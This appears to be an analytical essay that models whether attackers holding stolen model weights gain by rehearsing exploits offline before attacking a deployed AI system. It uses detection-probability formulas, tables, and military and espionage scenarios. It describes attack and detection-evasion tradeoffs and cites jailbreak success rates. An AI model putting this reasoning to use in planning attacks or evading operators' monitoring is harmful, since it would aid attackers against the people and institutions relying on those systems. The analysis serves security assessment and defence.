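With a *p* of 0.2 and an *R* of 0.63, the break-even detection probability is about 15%. An attacker who expects the operator to notice fewer than 15% of failures has a better chance with untested attempts. If only the first try counts, the detection probability doesn't matter, and the tested attempt is more likely to succeed (0.63 against 0.2).

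| Chance that a failure alerts the operator | One tested attempt | Untested attempts, p = 0.2 | Untested attempts, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 96% | 67% |
| 5% | 63% | 83% | 29% |
| 10% | 63% | 71% | 17% |
| 25% | 63% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| 100% | 63% | 20% | 2% |

The last column is closer to the best-defended current models. Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in about 2% of its attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 with the detectors on. At that rate the break-even point falls to about 1%, so trial and error beats the tested exploit only when attempts are very unlikely to be detected. But a model that resists 98% of attempts probably has fewer exploits that work 95% of the time, so the tested attacker's 63% would also be harder to reach.

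The break-even point also changes with *R*. In the next table, *p* is still 0.2, and the operation takes place 90 days after the rehearsal unless the table gives another period.

| Assumption about the target | R | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.78 | 7% |
| One change in ten breaks the exploit | 0.76 | 8% |
| Half of all changes break it | 0.70 | 11% |
| Every change breaks it | 0.63 | 15% |
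| Every change breaks it, and changes come at Fireworks's rate | 0.45 | 30% |
| Every change breaks it, and the copy is a year old | 0.33 | 51% |
| Every change breaks it, and the operator has customised the system, so the copy has a 30% chance of matching | 0.29 | 62% |

With a year-old copy or a customised target, rehearsal helps only against an operator who notices more than half of all failures.

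### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that untested attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, but an average success rate of 20% can include goals that the attacker will never reach. If half of all goals are out of reach and attempts at the other half work 40% of the time, the average is still 20%, but *P* at a detection probability of 10% is 0.43 instead of 0.71. *P* can't exceed 0.5 even when the detection probability is zero, so the tested exploit is more likely to succeed at every detection probability.

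The formula also does not account for a skilled attacker's ability to learn from failures. If each refusal gives a hint about what the filter blocks, later attempts improve and *P* rises. The live system is the best source of these hints because it is the target.

Time may run out as well. With room for only *N* attempts, the chance of success is

P(N) = p(1 − xᴺ) / (1 − x), where x = (1 − p)(1 − d)

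If *p* is 0.2, the attacker needs at least five attempts to beat 0.63 when the operator notices no failures, and at least seven when the operator notices one failure in ten.

Detection doesn't always stop an attacker at once. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, estimates that a military whose image-recognition systems were attacked would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software. The time needed to notice the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, on how often people check the system's output and on statistical alerts. If an operator reads the logs on Fridays, an attacker who starts on Monday has most of a week before the operator sees the attack. But one suspicious message may make staff look harder at the next, so the chance of detection, *d*, can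 rise with each failure.

Attackers have to guess *d*. Hawkes of Isosceles says they tend to assume that a crash will expose them. If they assumed the same of a refused message, they would set *d* at 100% and never try twice.

The comparison also understates the chances of the attacker with copied weights, who can retry too. In the example, with a detection probability of 10%, repeating the tested exploit until it works or the operator notices raises the chance of success from 63% to 73%. The break-even point drops from 15% to about 9%. The gain is small because most of the exploit's failures would recur on the next try.

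Better still, this attacker can open with the tested exploit and, if it fails unnoticed, go on to the untested inputs that a black-box attacker would have used. At a detection probability of 10%, that gives

0.63 + (0.37 × 0.9 × 0.71) = 0.87

Black-box attempts alone gave 0.71. The gain from having a copy would be smaller if whatever blocked the tested exploit also blocked the others. Even so, a copy cannot lower this attacker's chances at the moment of use, so the attacker has to decide whether the improvement justifies stealing one.

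If the developer discovers the theft, the operator may change models before the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence in which the operator trains several models, deploys one, and replaces it with another on credible evidence that someone has stolen its parameters. The thief then faces a model he has never tested. With a 30% chance that the developer notices the theft and the operator switches in time, *R* falls from 0.63 to 0.44.

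Zhang and colleagues think shelving usually does more harm than good, because each model gets only part of the training data. In their tests, a classifier trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy under attack, while models trained on a third of it kept 10% to 12%. This problem doesn't apply to an operator who buys finished models from several companies, as the Pentagon now does.

The formula counts only successes and leaves out the risk of detection. At a detection probability of 10%, a black-box campaign that runs until it succeeds or is noticed ends in detection 29% of the time, compared with about 4% for a single tested attempt. If detection would hurt a spy service as much as success would help it, the break-even point falls from 15% to about 6%.

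### Two operations

Suppose an attacker wants to disrupt the AI system that sorts incoming reports at an enemy headquarters during the hour before a dawn air strike. Slowing the system down may be enough, without making it give any particular answer. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) covers four documented classes of attack on AI infrastructure, including one that exhausts a system's computing resources.

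An attacker who can make an attempt every twenty minutes has time for three. A headquarters on alert might notice half of all failures. Three untested attempts would then have a 31% chance of producing a success, while the tested exploit would have a 63% chance of succeeding on its first use and a 66% chance within three. The black-box attacker could improve those odds by practising on the live system in the preceding weeks, but every failure would risk warning the headquarters that someone was interested in it.

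Rehearsal is clearly the better option here, but a planner might still reject it because a 37% chance that the system keeps working is a lot to accept with aircraft already in the air. Stealing a fresh copy a week before the strike would raise *R* only to about 0.77, because the uncertainty about the configuration remains. A planner would more likely keep the exploit as one of two methods. If jamming independently succeeded 80% of the time, the chance that either jamming or the tested exploit would work would be 93%.

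A long collection effort is a different problem. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, described the operation in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). About 18,000 organisations installed the tainted updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, directing each intrusion by hand. They went undetected for about 14 months.

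SolarWinds was not an attack on an AI system, and it went well for the hackers for a long time, but it shows that a patient intelligence service can work against many organisations at once for more than a year without any of them raising the alarm. If failed attempts on ministries' AI assistants were as easy to overlook, and each had a 1% chance of being detected, untested attempts would eventually succeed at about 96% of the ministries, compared with about 80% for the tested exploit, even with retries.

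Most rehearsals would also be out of date before a 14-month effort ended. At the average rate of change, an endpoint has only a 37% chance of staying the same that long. Attackers who work on the live system always test the current version, so they need only some more attempts after an update. Someone rehearsing on a stolen copy would have to steal the weights again.

Detection is a greater risk in collection if the service needs many successes from one target. If every document requires new attempts that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance of getting *k* documents before anyone notices is Pᵏ, where P is the chance of getting one. With a 1% chance of detection per failed attempt, that is 96% for one document, 68% for ten and 2% for a hundred. The service would do better to find one input that works and keep using it. It would then have a tested exploit, but would have done the testing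 where the operator could detect it.

### Analysts on either side

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps public catalogues of attack techniques. Its entry *Verify Attack* describes attackers who confirm on an offline copy of a model that their method works and then use it "at a later time of their choosing". The victim will have trouble detecting the test, and the attackers may test once and then use the method against many devices that run copies of the same model. A companion entry, *Full AI Model Access*, lists stealing the model as a way to prepare for such a test.

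Other specialists agree that theft makes a model easier to attack. Lohn (2020) argues in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that stealing a model "facilitates all the other attacks" he discusses. In his hypothetical example, attackers who want a spy drone to misidentify its targets break into the company that designed it, without touching the drone. Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, whose team demonstrated a way to steal a model without hacking the device that runs it, told Space War (2024) that a stolen model becomes more vulnerable because outsiders can study its weaknesses. An approximate copy may be enough, since *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports that attacks on image classifiers succeeded as often with a close enough approximation as with an exact copy.

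The calculations partly support this case. Rehearsal roughly triples the chance of success on a first attempt, from 20% to 63%. It also lets the planner identify which exploits to discard, which a black-box attacker learns only by failing in public. But a rehearsed exploit still fails more than one time in three, so "dependable" overstates its reliability, and MITRE's entry does not discuss what happens if the target changes before the chosen time.

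Lohn also makes the main counterargument, that the system around the model is the attackers' main challenge. If someone tricks a car's vision software into reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic or the driver notices.

Lohn also worked with Zhang and colleagues on the RAND study, which measured how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. The researchers attacked a simple image classifier that labeled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

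| What the attackers knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights, and therefore everything | 8% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Attackers without the weights prepared on substitute models they trained themselves. Having the weights gave attackers a ten-point advantage over knowing nothing, but only a two-point advantage over knowing the design and the data. Zhang and colleagues judged that even the least informed attack would be enough to disrupt an operation, though they caution that results will vary by model. The advantage of having the weights could be much larger for a language model with many layers of safety training.

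Their field experiment more closely resembles a rehearsed operation. They prepared printed patterns meant to stop detection software from locating a Jeep, using complete knowledge of three detection models, including their exact weights. In digital tests, detection fell to nearly zero. They then drove the Jeep through open country while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns confused the software at some heights below about 100 feet, but failed above that because the camera could no longer make them out. Despite their knowledge of the models and their success in digital tests, the attackers could not control where the camera would be.

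Hiding a moving vehicle requires a more reliable exploit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a pattern that fools the software 99% of the time would still let it identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, enough to track it. The study is several years old and did not test language models. An input that reaches a chatbot as text doesn't get smaller with distance, so it wouldn't fail in this particular way, though a filter or a program that reformats documents could have a similar effect.

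In the main example, rehearsal on the copy raised the chance of success from 20% to 95%, a gain of 75 percentage points. Uncertainty about the configuration reduces that gain by 17 points and 90 days of possible updates reduce it by another 15, which leaves 43, more than half. The gain falls to 13 points if the copy is a year old and to nine if the target is customised. The strongest version of the sceptics' case, that configuration and updates remove most of what rehearsal gains, therefore holds for the classified systems that a military attacker would most want to reach, but not for a public service running on default settings that the attacker copied recently.

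Most analysts who write about stolen weights worry about risks other than attacks on the deployed original. RAND's 2024 study, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, emphasises that a thief could abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights to those of openly published ones. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, lists reasons such as removing a model's safeguards, selling it to another state or using it to speed up AI research, but does not include attacking the deployed original.

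Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the developer releases a better model. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants, and that a model capable of doing something terrible is still capable of it after its successor appears. Weights stolen to attack the deployed system, however, lose their value once the operator switches to another model.

There is also no public case that could be used to check either side's estimate. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.
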